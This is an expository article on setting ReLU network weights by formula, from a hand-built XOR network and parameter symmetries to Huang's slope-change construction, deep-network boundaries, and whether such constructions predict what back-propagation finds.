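# Neural network weights set by formula, and what they show about trained networks

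## What does it mean to set a network's weights by formula?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers nearly always find the weights by training. A program starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. For a small network, someone who knows what it should compute can instead set the weights directly, using a formula or a program, and check by arithmetic that they work.

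A construction is a network whose weights come from a formula or program. A training solution is the weights that training ends at, together with the function they compute. People can understand a construction because its author had a reason for every weight. Trained weights come with no such reasons, which makes constructions a tempting guide to what happens inside trained networks.

### Units, loss and training

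A standard building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias) to get a total z, and outputs σ(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero if not. A hidden layer is a row of such units between the input and the output. It is called hidden because the training data specify what the output should be but not what the units in between should do (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016, in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*).

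The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. Squared-error loss, for instance, averages the squared gap between the output and the correct answer over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by replacing each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Back-propagation computes the slopes. It runs the network forward, compares the output with the correct answer, and uses the chain rule to work back from the output error, layer by layer. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, pointed out that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one.

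### A hand-built network for XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A model without a hidden layer cannot compute it: the best linear fit under squared error outputs 0.5 for every input. Two hidden ReLUs are enough:

f(x1, x2) = σ(x1 + x2) − 2σ(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1, x2 | σ(x1 + x2) | σ(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
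| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

One unit counts the ones, and the other stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, in which case its output weight of −2 cancels the count of 2. As a function of the sum x1 + x2, the network's output stays at 0 until the sum passes 0, then rises, and falls once the sum passes 1. The points where a piecewise linear function changes slope are called knots. The slope changes by +1 at the first knot and by −2 at the second, and these changes equal the two output weights.

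The same network can illustrate gradient descent. Changing the −2 to −1.5 raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 0.5. The squared-error loss, averaged over the four inputs, is then ¼ × 0.5² = 0.0625, and its slope with respect to the changed weight is ¼ × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves that weight to −1.525, back toward −2, and also changes some of the other weights.

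### One function, many weight lists

We can write each hidden unit as its two input weights and bias, followed by its output weight. The XOR network is then (1, 1, 0 → 1) and (1, 1, −1 → −2). Next, we reverse the order of the units. We halve the input weights and bias of the unit that is now first and double its output weight, then triple the input weights and bias of the other unit and divide its output weight by three. The result is (½, ½, −½ → −4) and (3, 3, 0 → ⅓). All eight numbers differ, position by position, from the original list, but the two networks give the same output for every input.

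Such a change is a symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the strictest kind as a transformation g of the weights θ with f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights and inputs. Reordering works for any type of unit. Rescaling works for ReLUs because σ(cz) = cσ(z) whenever c is positive, but it fails for the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh units. A hidden layer of d ReLUs therefore has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units) and d free scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

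So the distance between two weight lists is a poor guide to whether the networks differ. Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can even produce a network that doesn't compute it. For example, averaging the original XOR network with a copy whose units are swapped gives a network that computes −σ(x1 + x2 − ½). When exactly one input is 1, it outputs −0.5 instead of 1.

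A fair comparison has to remove the symmetries first. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) do this for two-unit networks. They describe each unit by the line in the input plane where it switches on, the side on which it is active, and an output weight that absorbs the unit's scale. They then try both orders of the units and keep the closer fit. Larger networks can have symmetries besides reordering and rescaling. For example, the tent-shaped function σ(x+1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x−1) can also be written as σ(1−x) − 2σ(−x) + σ(−x−1). Each unit in the second version is active on the opposite side, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one version into the other.

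### Where the formula comes from

Some constructions start from a known target function. Huang (2024), in *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer*, takes a piecewise linear function of one variable and computes the weights from its slopes and the points where they change. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, combines hat-shaped functions into networks whose outputs together form a shape with the topology of a sphere, in any chosen dimension. In both cases the correct output is known for every input, so a proof can cover all inputs.

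Other constructions start from training data, which gives the right answers only at the sampled points. In linear regression, a closed formula turns the examples into the best-fitting weights. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a language model replaced the formula. It saw a table of examples and wrote every weight without running an optimiser. On one artificial dataset, designed to be free of noise, it identified the direction that separates the two classes, dropped an uninformative column and corrected for the correlation between two others. The resulting network classified all 80 held-out rows correctly. On a noisier dataset, the written network scored 88%, the true rule 90%, and ordinary penalised logistic regression 94%. The true rule sets the best accuracy to expect, so the regression's higher score was luck on a small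 test set.

The starting point can also be a written specification or program. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) gives the example of compiling a program over binary signals into a recurrent ReLU network (one that feeds its state back into itself) that follows the program for 100,000 steps. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 126 construction problems without allowing any training or fitting. It solved all 85 problems in which the supplied material determined the answer exactly, but only 19 of the 41 that they graded on real data the model had not seen.

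These differences are hard to see with XOR because its four-row table serves as the target function on 0s and 1s, the complete training set and the specification. On most problems, the person building the network has only one of the three.

### Four claims a construction can support

The weakest is an existence claim, which says that some setting of the weights makes this architecture compute the target function. The table above proves this for XOR without using a loss or a training run. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) has a theorem of this type, with explicit weights that make an architecture carry out a given set of if-then rules. The paper notes that the theorem does not show that gradient descent converges to or near those weights.

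An optimality claim is the stronger claim that the constructed weights are a minimum of the loss used in training. Judging it requires knowing the loss. Under squared error, the XOR network has zero loss, which is the lowest possible because squares cannot be negative. But the usual loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which converts the output into a probability and takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. That probability never reaches 1 with finite weights, so no finite weights reach zero loss. Theiss and colleagues construct XOR networks whose outputs are +1/√2 for label 1 and −1/√2 for label 0, and show that multiplying the output by a factor τ gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−τ/√2)). This loss is about 0.40 at τ = 1 and below 0.001 at τ = 10, and it keeps falling as τ grows.

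The hand-built weights also stop being a minimum when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, as it does in many training runs, although they still compute XOR. The squares of the network's eight numbers sum to 10. Rescaling each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length lowers the sum to 2√2 + 4√3, about 9.76, without changing the function.

A match claim is that trained networks have the constructed weights, up to symmetry, or run the same algorithm. Supporting it requires looking inside trained networks. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts, with inputs coded as −1 and +1. They used cross-entropy loss and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The loss fell below 10⁻¹² in 296 runs. After they removed differences due to reordering and rescaling, the networks from those runs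 formed six types.

One type, with 34 networks, is the hand-built solution. With its inputs recoded as 0 and 1, its closed form is √2·[σ(x1 + x2) − 2σ(x1 + x2 − 1)] − 1/√2, which is the formula above, stretched and shifted to suit the loss. The trained networks stretch it further, as expected when the loss keeps falling. The most common type, with 88 networks, computes 1 − σ(x1 + x2 − 1) − σ(1 − x1 − x2), again up to a stretch and a shift. This agrees with the hand-built formula throughout the square between the four inputs but can differ from it outside. At x1 + x2 = −1, for example, it gives −1 instead of 0. Of the 296 networks, 140 belong to types that use the difference of the inputs instead of their sum. Their closed forms give the answer 0 at the midpoint (½, ½), where the hand-built formula gives 1.

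All six types are right on all four training inputs and can approach zero loss, so no one could have predicted from optimality which of them training would produce. The share of successful networks that match the construction also depends on how strictly a match is defined. About 11% have the constructed weights up to symmetry, stretch and shift, while 53% belong to a type with the same closed form inside the square.

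The remaining claim, about dynamics, is that gradient descent leads from a usual random start to the constructed solution. Testing this claim means counting the failed runs too. Of 1,000 runs, 34 produced the hand-built type and 704 never reached the loss threshold. According to the textbook, gradient descent "could converge" to the hand-built weights, but in practice it would usually not find such clean integers. Repairing a slightly damaged copy, as in the example with −1.5, is much easier than reaching the solution from a random start.

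The frequencies also apply to a particular set-up. Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times with S-shaped units and got stuck only twice. They printed one trained network beside a hand-drawn one and called it "a sort of mirror image", which is evidence of a match in one run but not of how often training ends there. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their six types are the only ones under other optimisers or starting distributions.

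A proof can establish part of the link between weights set by formula and weights found by training. *Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) shows that, for an older kind of network with its own training rule, weights computed as averages of the data are a fixed point of that rule on average, apart from a residual drift. Training that starts at those weights mostly stays there. This doesn't establish that training from other starting points will reach them, and such training can fail badly. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that play previously unpublished games, and the same architectures failed when trained from scratch.

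Researchers disagree about how much the known constructions explain about trained networks. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, holds that a theory built on them explains the solutions back-propagation finds. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that formal constructions don't guarantee that gradient training will reach their weights, and it treats the conditions under which training does so as unresolved.

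## How can weights be written down for any piecewise linear function?

Huang's theory starts with functions of one input whose graphs are made of connected straight segments. In the XOR network, the output weights 1 and −2 were the changes of slope at the two knots. In 2024 Huang generalized this pattern into a method that gives the weights of a one-hidden-layer network mostly by subtraction.

### One unit per knot

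A unit σ(x − t) outputs 0 up to its knot t and rises with slope 1 after it. With an output weight λ, it adds a ramp of slope λ to the right of t and changes nothing to the left. Suppose the network already produces the right line up to t, with slope m, and the function should continue with slope m′. Adding (m′ − m)·σ(x − t) produces the new slope. The ramp starts at height zero, so the two segments meet without a jump. If we number the slopes m₁, m₂ and so on from left to right, the unit at the k-th knot gets the output weight

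λₖ = mₖ₊₁ − mₖ

This leaves the first segment, which has no segment before it to build on. Write it as m₁x + c, on an interval that starts at 0. A line has two adjustable numbers, so Huang uses two units. Their knots p and q lie at or to the left of 0, with p < q, so both units are active throughout the interval. Together they output λₚ(x − p) + λ_q(x − q), which must equal m₁x + c. Matching the slopes and then the constants gives two equations:

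λₚ + λ_q = m₁

−pλₚ − qλ_q = c

The solution is

λₚ = (m₁q + c)/(q − p) and λ_q = −(m₁p + c)/(q − p)

The numerator in the formula for λₚ is the height that the first line would have at q if we extended it backwards. At q, only the unit with knot p is active, and it outputs q − p, so its weight must be that height divided by q − p.

A function with ζ segments has ζ − 1 knots between them. With one unit for each knot and two helper units, the network has ζ + 1 units.

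For example, suppose a function f on [0, 1] starts at height 1 and has slopes 2, −1 and 4, with knots at 0.5 and 0.8. If the helper knots are p = −1 and q = 0, their weights are λₚ = (2·0 + 1)/1 = 1 and λ_q = −(2·(−1) + 1)/1 = 1. Each remaining weight is the change in slope at its knot, which is −1 − 2 = −3 at 0.5 and 4 − (−1) = 5 at 0.8.

| Unit | Slope before its knot | Slope after its knot | Output weight |
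|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x + 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| σ(x) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| σ(x − 0.5) | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| σ(x − 0.8) | −1 | 4 | 5 |

At x = 1 the network outputs 2 + 1 − 3·0.5 + 5·0.2 = 2.5. This matches the graph, where f rises from 1 to 2, falls to 1.7 at x = 0.8, and then rises by 0.8 to 2.5. As the table shows, the helper weights are also slope changes, but at the edge of the interval or outside it, where the function's values don't matter.

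Once the knots are fixed and every input weight is 1, only one set of output weights works. The helper knots can be chosen freely, though. Moving them to −2 and −1 changes their output weights to −1 and 3. In this example, a single helper would be enough, because 2σ(x + 0.5) equals 2x + 1 on the whole interval. To handle any first line, the construction needs one more hidden unit than the function has pieces, because Huang's output unit has no bias. If the output unit could add a constant, c + m₁σ(x) would always produce the first segment with one hidden unit.

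For a curved target, the recipe applies to connected line segments that approximate the curve. Dividing x² from 0 to 1 into ten equal steps gives segments with slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on, so the unit for each later segment has an output weight of 0.2. The largest error is 0.0025, and halving the step divides it by four. A sum of ReLUs is continuous, so it can't reproduce a jump exactly. It can approximate a jump from 0 to 1 with a steep ramp, but a ramp of width 0.001 needs output weights of 1,000 and −1,000.

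### The debt to spline theory

A continuous chain of segments is the simplest kind of spline, a function that joins polynomials at knots. Mathematicians knew how to build splines from ramps long before ReLU networks became popular. Huang takes these ramps, which spline theorists call one-sided bases, from textbooks by Chui (1992) and Schumaker (2007). Huang also credits Breiman's 1993 work on "hinging hyperplanes", which includes a proof that uses the same ramps and also holds for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. Balestriero and Baraniuk later extended Breiman's work to networks with several outputs and wrote many deep networks as compositions of splines.

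Spline theorists usually prefer B-splines, which are zero except near a few knots. A ramp never returns to zero, so changing its output weight changes the graph everywhere to the right of its knot. We have to change three output weights together to raise f at 0.5 without changing its values at 0, 0.8 and 1. This is unavoidable in a ReLU network because its units are ramps.

Huang's own contribution is to treat the construction as a guide to trained networks. Huang (2022), in *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks*, objected that many existing constructions contain subnetworks with fixed weights or unusual wiring that engineers rarely use. The paper suggests that training is more likely to reach solutions built from very simple rules. This is a reason to choose one construction over another, but the slope-change formula gives no evidence for it. The formula proves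 that there are weights that make the network compute f. If the training examples lie exactly on f, it also proves that these weights minimize the squared error on those examples.

### Units that switch on to the left

When training starts, about half of the input weights are usually negative. A unit with a negative input weight, such as σ(t − x), is active to the left of its knot and outputs zero to the right. Huang therefore extends the construction to "two-sided bases", which combine units with positive and negative input weights.

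The two kinds are related by the identity

σ(x − t) = σ(t − x) + (x − t)

Turning a unit around therefore doesn't change its output weight, but it removes a straight line from the network's output, which the helper units must add back. In the example, if we turn around the unit at 0.5, its output weight stays at −3 and the missing line is −3(x − 0.5), or −3x + 1.5. The helpers produced 2x + 1 before and must now produce −x + 2.5. The formulas for the first segment give them output weights of 2.5 and −3.5.

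Another option is to put two units at each knot, one active to its left and one to its right. The left-active units can then produce the first segment together, so no helper knots are needed. With pairs at 0.5 and 0.8, the left-active weights a and b must satisfy a(0.5 − x) + b(0.8 − x) = 2x + 1, which gives a = −26/3 and b = 20/3. The two output weights at each knot must add up to the change of slope there, which is −3 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.8. The right-active weights are therefore −3 + 26/3 = 17/3 and 5 − 20/3 = −5/3.

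This makes three networks for one function, each with four hidden units:

- σ(x + 1) + σ(x) − 3σ(x − 0.5) + 5σ(x − 0.8)
- 2.5σ(x + 1) − 3.5σ(x) − 3σ(0.5 − x) + 5σ(x − 0.8)
- −(26/3)σ(0.5 − x) + (17/3)σ(x − 0.5) + (20/3)σ(0.8 − x) − (5/3)σ(x − 0.8)

They agree everywhere on [0, 1]. At x = −1, however, they output 0, −4.5 and −1, so no symmetry turns one into another.

With two fixed helpers and one unit per knot, the number of alternatives doubles with each added knot, because each unit can be active on either side of its knot and each pattern of sides has its own set of output weights. Ten knots allow 1,024 patterns. Units can also share a knot and a side. Only their combined effect then matters, so the −3 could be split into a −1 and a −2.

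Huang proves that one- and two-sided bases cover every one-hidden-layer network that computes a given piecewise linear function of one input, except when fewer than two units can produce the first segment. This holds because a unit with a nonzero input weight has exactly one knot and is active on exactly one side of it. The theorem therefore applies to trained weights as well as constructed ones, and Huang checked it on small trained networks. It doesn't predict which of the many patterns training will produce.

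### Several inputs: one number per hyperplane

With two inputs, a unit σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) switches on at the line where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. With three inputs this boundary is a plane, and in general it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Huang calls these boundaries knots too.

The slope-change rule survives in this form:

s₂(x) = s₁(x) + λ·(w·x + b)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the linear functions on the two sides of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Two linear functions that agree on a hyperplane can differ only by a multiple of w·x + b, so given s₁, a single number λ determines s₂. The slope can therefore change only in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. If the hyperplane is x₁ = 0.5, for example, the slope along x₁ can take any new value, but the slope along x₂ must stay the same.

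With one input, the construction worked through the knots from left to right. Hyperplanes have no left-to-right order, so Huang instead defines a "strict partial order" of knots, a relation like "less than" that need not rank every pair. Hyperplanes are in the order l₁ ≺ l₂ ≺ l₃ if there is a chain of neighbouring regions in which each step crosses the next hyperplane, switches on its unit and leaves the earlier units on. Sliding a line across a square in parallel steps gives such a chain, made of strips, and turning a line about a point outside the square gives one made of wedges.

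Along a chain, the construction works as it did with one input. With n inputs, a linear function has n slopes and a constant, so n + 1 units that are active everywhere produce the first piece. Each further piece takes one more unit. A chain of ζ pieces therefore needs ζ + n units, or ζ + 1 when n = 1.

A single chain of strips is a poor tool for approximation, however. If all the boundaries are vertical lines, the slope along x₂ is the same in every strip. Huang therefore combines several orders, built one after another. The regions already finished must lie where the later units are silent, so that later steps don't disturb them. A 3 × 3 grid on the unit square is the simplest illustration. This table gives the source of the linear function in each cell:

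| | x₁ below ⅓ | x₁ from ⅓ to ⅔ | x₁ above ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ above ⅔ | unit at x₂ = ⅔ | continuity | continuity |
| x₂ from ⅓ to ⅔ | unit at x₂ = ⅓ | continuity | continuity |
| x₂ below ⅓ | three starting units | unit at x₁ = ⅓ | unit at x₁ = ⅔ |

The vertical lines form one order and build the bottom row, and the horizontal lines form another and build the left column. No units are left for the remaining four cells, but they need none because of Huang's "continuity restriction". The piece on the middle cell must agree with its left neighbour along one edge and with its lower neighbour along another. Two lines that cross determine a plane, so the only possible piece is the left neighbour's piece plus the lower neighbour's piece, minus the starting piece. The pieces on the other three cells follow in the same way.

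Any of these units can also be turned around, as with one input, since the starting units can absorb the missing linear function.

### The freedom that is lost

With the continuity restriction, a 10 × 10 grid has 100 pieces but needs only 21 units. Lines in other positions give even more pieces per unit. In the 2022 paper, Huang used the fact that the pieces correspond to the regions into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. Twenty lines in the plane, with no two parallel and no three through one point, make 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions.

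The number of pieces is a poor measure of how many functions the network can compute. With one input and fixed knots, we can choose every slope independently. On the 10 × 10 grid, the 100 pieces have 300 slopes and constants in total, but we can choose only 21 numbers. The other pieces need no extra units, but their slopes and constants follow from those 21 choices.

A central theorem of Huang's 2024 paper is false for the grid that its proof uses. The theorem states that a fine enough grid of this kind lets a one-hidden-layer network approximate any function with continuous slopes on the square or on a higher-dimensional cube. With the proof's grid, every unit in the network depends on x₁ alone, depends on x₂ alone, or is linear across the whole square, so the output is always a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂). For any such sum, the values at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the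 values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). This isn't true of the product x₁x₂, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. A network approximating x₁x₂ must therefore be wrong by at least ¼ at one of the corners, however fine the grid. Huang measures error by root-mean-square distance over the square. By that measure, the closest sum to x₁x₂ is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − ¼, and its error is 1/12.

The mistake in the proof is the claim that a small error in one cell stays small in the next. If the values at three corners of a cell of side h are correct, the forced value at the fourth corner differs from the product by h². The square contains 1/h² cells, so these errors add up to 1 for any h.

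The remedy is to use lines in more directions. The product can be written as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Each squared term on the right depends on a single combination of the inputs, so the one-input recipe applies to it. With knots 0.1 apart along both diagonals, 41 units keep the error below 0.001 everywhere on the input square. Huang notes that earlier proofs that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function usually relied on ridge functions, which vary in only one direction. The general result therefore holds, but the grid construction doesn't prove it.

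One hidden layer can't compute some other functions exactly, whatever lines it uses. Its slope changes by the same amount all along each line, so a crease in the graph can't stop partway across the square. One example is the function that equals the smaller of x₁ − ½ and x₂ − ½ when both inputs exceed ½, and is zero elsewhere. It has a crease along x₁ = ½, but only where x₂ is above ½. A single hidden layer can approximate this function as closely as we like, but no finite number of units in that layer can compute it exactly.

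### Deep networks and bent boundaries

A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. On the unit square, this network computes the function exactly:

- The first layer has the units u = σ(x₁), which simply passes x₁ on, and d = σ(x₁ − x₂).
- The second layer has one unit, v = σ(u − d − ½), and the network outputs v.

When x₁ is the smaller input, d is zero and v equals σ(x₁ − ½). When x₂ is smaller, d equals x₁ − x₂. Subtracting d from x₁ leaves x₂, so v equals σ(x₂ − ½). For the input (0.9, 0.7), d is 0.2 and the output is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, which matches 0.7 − 0.5.

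In July 2026 Huang extended the theory to deep networks with the concept of a path. A path is the set of units that are active for a given input, together with the links between them. Inputs with the same path form a region, and on each region the network computes a single linear function. The example has four:

| Region | Active units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ < ½ | u | 0 |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ > ½ | u, v | x₁ − ½ |
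| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ < ½ | u, d | 0 |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > ½ | u, d, v | x₂ − ½ |

The boundary of v follows the vertical line x₁ = ½ down from the top of the square to the centre, turns a right angle and continues along x₂ = ½. The turn happens exactly where the boundary meets the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the knot of d. Huang shows that this is the general mechanism. Suppose a deeper unit has the boundary w₁·x + b₁ = 0 while some shallower unit is off, and the shallower unit's own knot is w·x + b = 0. Once the shallower unit switches on, the deeper unit's boundary becomes

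(w₁·x + b₁) + β·(w·x + b) = 0

where β depends on the weights that link the two units. In the example β is −1, which turns x₁ − ½ = 0 into x₂ − ½ = 0. At a point where the old boundary meets the shallower knot, both brackets are zero, so the new boundary passes through the same point. The boundary bends there without breaking. If the old boundary is parallel to the shallower knot, the new one is parallel to it too.

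A unit's boundary can bend wherever it crosses a knot from a shallower layer. It can therefore be a long bent line, two separate lines or a closed shape. For example, four first-layer units can compute |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½|, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). A second-layer unit that subtracts this sum from ¼ is active only inside a diamond around the centre of the square. Its output forms a pyramid over the diamond and is zero everywhere else.

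The slope-change rule also applies to neighbouring regions, whose paths differ in one unit. The two linear functions again differ by λ·(w·x + b), but λ is now found by multiplying the weights along each active route from the new unit to the output and adding up the products. In the example, the route from d to the output passes through v. Where v is active, λ is −1 and the graph has a crease along the diagonal. The crease can end in the middle of the square because λ is 0 where v is off and there is no active route.

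Constructing weights for a deep network is harder because a shallow unit's outgoing weights both set the change of slope at the unit's own knot and bend the boundaries of the deeper units. In the example, the single weight of −1 from d to v does both, so we couldn't change one effect without changing the other. When the unit feeds several units in the next layer, Huang writes down one linear equation for the slope change and one for each boundary that has to be in a particular place. The construction can continue if some choice of the outgoing weights satisfies all the equations.

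For functions of one input, Huang gives a procedure that, instead of solving for everything at once, places the units for successive knots in different layers, starting with the deepest. After placing a unit in a shallower layer, it checks whether a deeper unit now has a knot in the wrong place. If so, it moves the new unit one layer deeper and tries again. In the worst case, all the knots end up in the last hidden layer, where the units can't affect each other, and the network works like one with a single hidden layer. So the guarantee that the procedure succeeds comes from the shallow construction, and it doesn't show that the extra layers are useful. A similar procedure for two inputs starts from the grid, and its proof has the same gap as the one for a single hidden layer.

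With one input, the number of units in the deep construction equals the number of hidden layers plus the number of pieces. Huang argues that fewer units could not handle every function with that many pieces, because each additional piece needs its own unit. This step is doubtful, because one unit in a deeper layer can have several knots. For instance, σ(|x − ½| − ¼) switches off at ¼ and on again at ¾. Repeating this effect from layer to layer can make the number of pieces grow exponentially with depth.

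## Does the piecewise linear construction explain what back-propagation finds?

Huang offers the slope-change method as an explanation of trained networks. In 2024 Huang wrote that the training solution for one input "could be completely understood", and that solutions for more inputs could be interpreted well "to some extent". The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that the theory explains the training solutions of deep networks.

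Huang splits the "black box" problem into two parts: explaining how the solution that back-propagation reaches works, and obtaining a desired solution deterministically. The 2024 paper addresses only the first. For the 2026 paper, Huang borrowed a standard from theoretical physics, under which a theory should account for as many experimental results as possible with a few simple principles. It should also be consistent, and effective at both explaining and predicting those results.

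### Eight trained networks

The experimental evidence in the two papers comes from eight networks. Huang drew their initial weights uniformly from −1 to 1 and trained them by ordinary back-propagation.

| Networks | Training data | Hidden units | Steps and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with one input | Points on functions with four linear pieces | 9 | 10,000 at 0.002 |
| Three with two inputs | 16(x₁³ + x₂³) + 3, sin 3(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 3, and (x₁ − 0.6)² + (x₂ − 0.3)², at points 0.1 apart | 20 | 4,000 at 0.01 |
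| Two deep networks with two inputs | The last of those functions again, and points on a piecewise linear function | Three layers of 6 | 5,000 at 0.05 |

For the one-input networks, Huang read off each unit's knot and the side on which it was active. One network had knots at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The two outer knots had both left-active and right-active units, and the left-active ones came in a group of three and a group of two. In another network, no unit was active on the whole interval, so left-active units at the knots had to produce the first segment, as in the construction without helper knots. In the remaining network, only five of the nine units had any effect on the interval, which is the minimum Huang had derived for a function with four pieces.

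Training must have brought the shared knots together, since randomly drawn units almost never have the same knot. The data partly explain why, because a knot in the middle of a straight run of points would spoil the fit unless another unit cancelled it. Huang calls units that share a knot and a side "equivalent units", but the theory gives no reason to expect them.

With two inputs, Huang drew the lines where the units switch on and sorted them into the orders described earlier. The network fitted to 16(x₁³ + x₂³) + 3 had two orders of four lines each, which crossed to form a grid, and three units that were active on almost the whole square. Its relative error was of order 0.001, and Huang took this as support for the grid theorem. But this target is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, which is the kind of function a grid can compute, so the run could not have revealed the theorem's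 failure on the product x₁x₂. The lines of the other two networks formed several overlapping grids, and Huang had to work through some leftover regions one at a time.

The boundaries in deep networks bend, so Huang used a program to find them. The program went through the square in steps of 0.002 and marked every point where the set of active units differed from the set at a neighbouring point. In the picture of the first deep network, the boundary of one third-layer unit is a closed polygon, which the theory allows and a single hidden layer can't produce. Huang then sorted the boundaries into five orders and described how someone could set the weights by hand to get the same picture. For the second network, Huang needed four orders.

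This procedure left room for judgement. Huang counted one unit as active on the whole square although it was inactive in a small part, adapted theorems whose conditions the trained network didn't quite meet, and left the smallest regions unlabelled. More importantly, Huang did all the sorting after training. Huang did not state in advance for any of the eight networks where the knots would be, how many units would share a knot or which way those units would face.

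### A description that also fits untrained networks

For one input, Huang's explanation rests on the theorem about one- and two-sided bases. The data, the loss and gradient descent play no part in its proof, so it applies just as well to a network that nobody has trained, such as this one with arbitrary weights:

0.9σ(0.5x + 0.4) + 0.3σ(2x − 1) − 1.1σ(0.8 − x)

Between 0 and 1, the function has slopes of 1.55, 2.15 and 1.05, changing by 0.6 at the knot 0.5 and by −1.1 at the knot 0.8. Each change equals the corresponding unit's output weight times the absolute value of its input weight, as the construction requires. Training a one-input network could not have contradicted the theorem, whether the network fitted the data well, fitted them badly or did not learn at all.

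The same is true of much of the theory for two or more inputs. At the end of the 2024 paper, Huang asks whether orders of lines and the continuity restriction can cover all the regions of any partition, and writes that if they can, we would completely understand the training solution. But the slope-change rule already gives the linear function on every region. We can start in any region and add or subtract λ(w·x + b) each time we cross a line. This works for every arrangement of lines, so we can't use it to predict which arrangement training will produce.

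A good defense of Huang is that the 2024 paper set out to describe the possible solutions, and it argues that controlling the training process is hard as long as the set of solutions is unknown. With a complete list, we can ask why a network's knots are where they are and why the slope changes by these amounts, which is more precise than asking why the network ended up with a certain table of numbers. The description also gives a meaning to every weight in a trained one-input network. The theories that do predict something about the outcome of training are also stated in terms of knots and slope changes.

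The reply supports a modest reading of "understood", in which we understand a solution if we can say what each part does. It doesn't meet Huang's own criterion of prediction. The closest thing to a prediction in the 2024 paper is the remark that one-sided solutions are rare. This is probably right, because if nine input weights are equally likely to start positive or negative, all nine have the same sign in only 2 of 512 cases. But this rarity follows from the random starting weights, so it would also hold before training.

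### Two perfect fits to four points

A small example shows what a prediction would have to add. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). Joining the dots gives the function

A(x) = σ(x − 1) − σ(x − 2)

which is flat up to 1, rises with slope 1 and is flat again from 2. Another function stays flat until 1.5 and then climbs twice as steeply:

B(x) = 2σ(x − 1.5) − 2σ(x − 2)

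A and B both pass through all four points, so both have zero loss. Each has two knots and two units, and obeys the slope-change formula. But they differ between the points. At x = 1.5, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0. A theory of the solution that training finds should let us predict the value there.

One way to choose is to prefer small weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this preference means for one-input ReLU networks with as many units as they need. Their penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. A unit with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope by an amount of size |aw|. Since ½(a² + w²) is never less than |aw|, and equals it when a and w are equally large, the smallest penalty for changing the slope by c is |c|. The penalty for a function is therefore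 its total slope change, counting increases and decreases in slope both as positive.

The total slope change can understate the cost. The line f(x) = x, for example, has no slope changes, but producing it takes two units, σ(x) − σ(−x), with a cost of 2. Savarese and colleagues proved that the exact cost is either the total slope change or the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right, whichever is larger.

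Both A and B are flat at the two ends, so only the slope changes count toward the total, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B.

A has a smaller total change in slope than any other fit. Between 1 and 2 the average slope must be 1, so the slope is at least 1 somewhere in that interval. On either side the average slope must be 0, so the slope must rise from 0 or below to at least 1 and then fall back to 0 or below, a total change of at least 2. The total is exactly 2 only if the slope never exceeds 1, and then it must equal 1 everywhere between 1 and 2. Only one function therefore fits this data with the smallest weights, and it predicts 0.5 at x = 1.5.

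Savarese and colleagues showed that for any set of points, joining the dots is always among the exact fits with the smallest weight penalty. They also showed that when training minimizes a loss plus λ times that penalty, some best solution has knots only at the data points' inputs, though it usually doesn't pass through the points. With squared errors added up over our four points and λ = 0.02, the best outputs are −0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 1.01, because a slightly gentler climb reduces λ times the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

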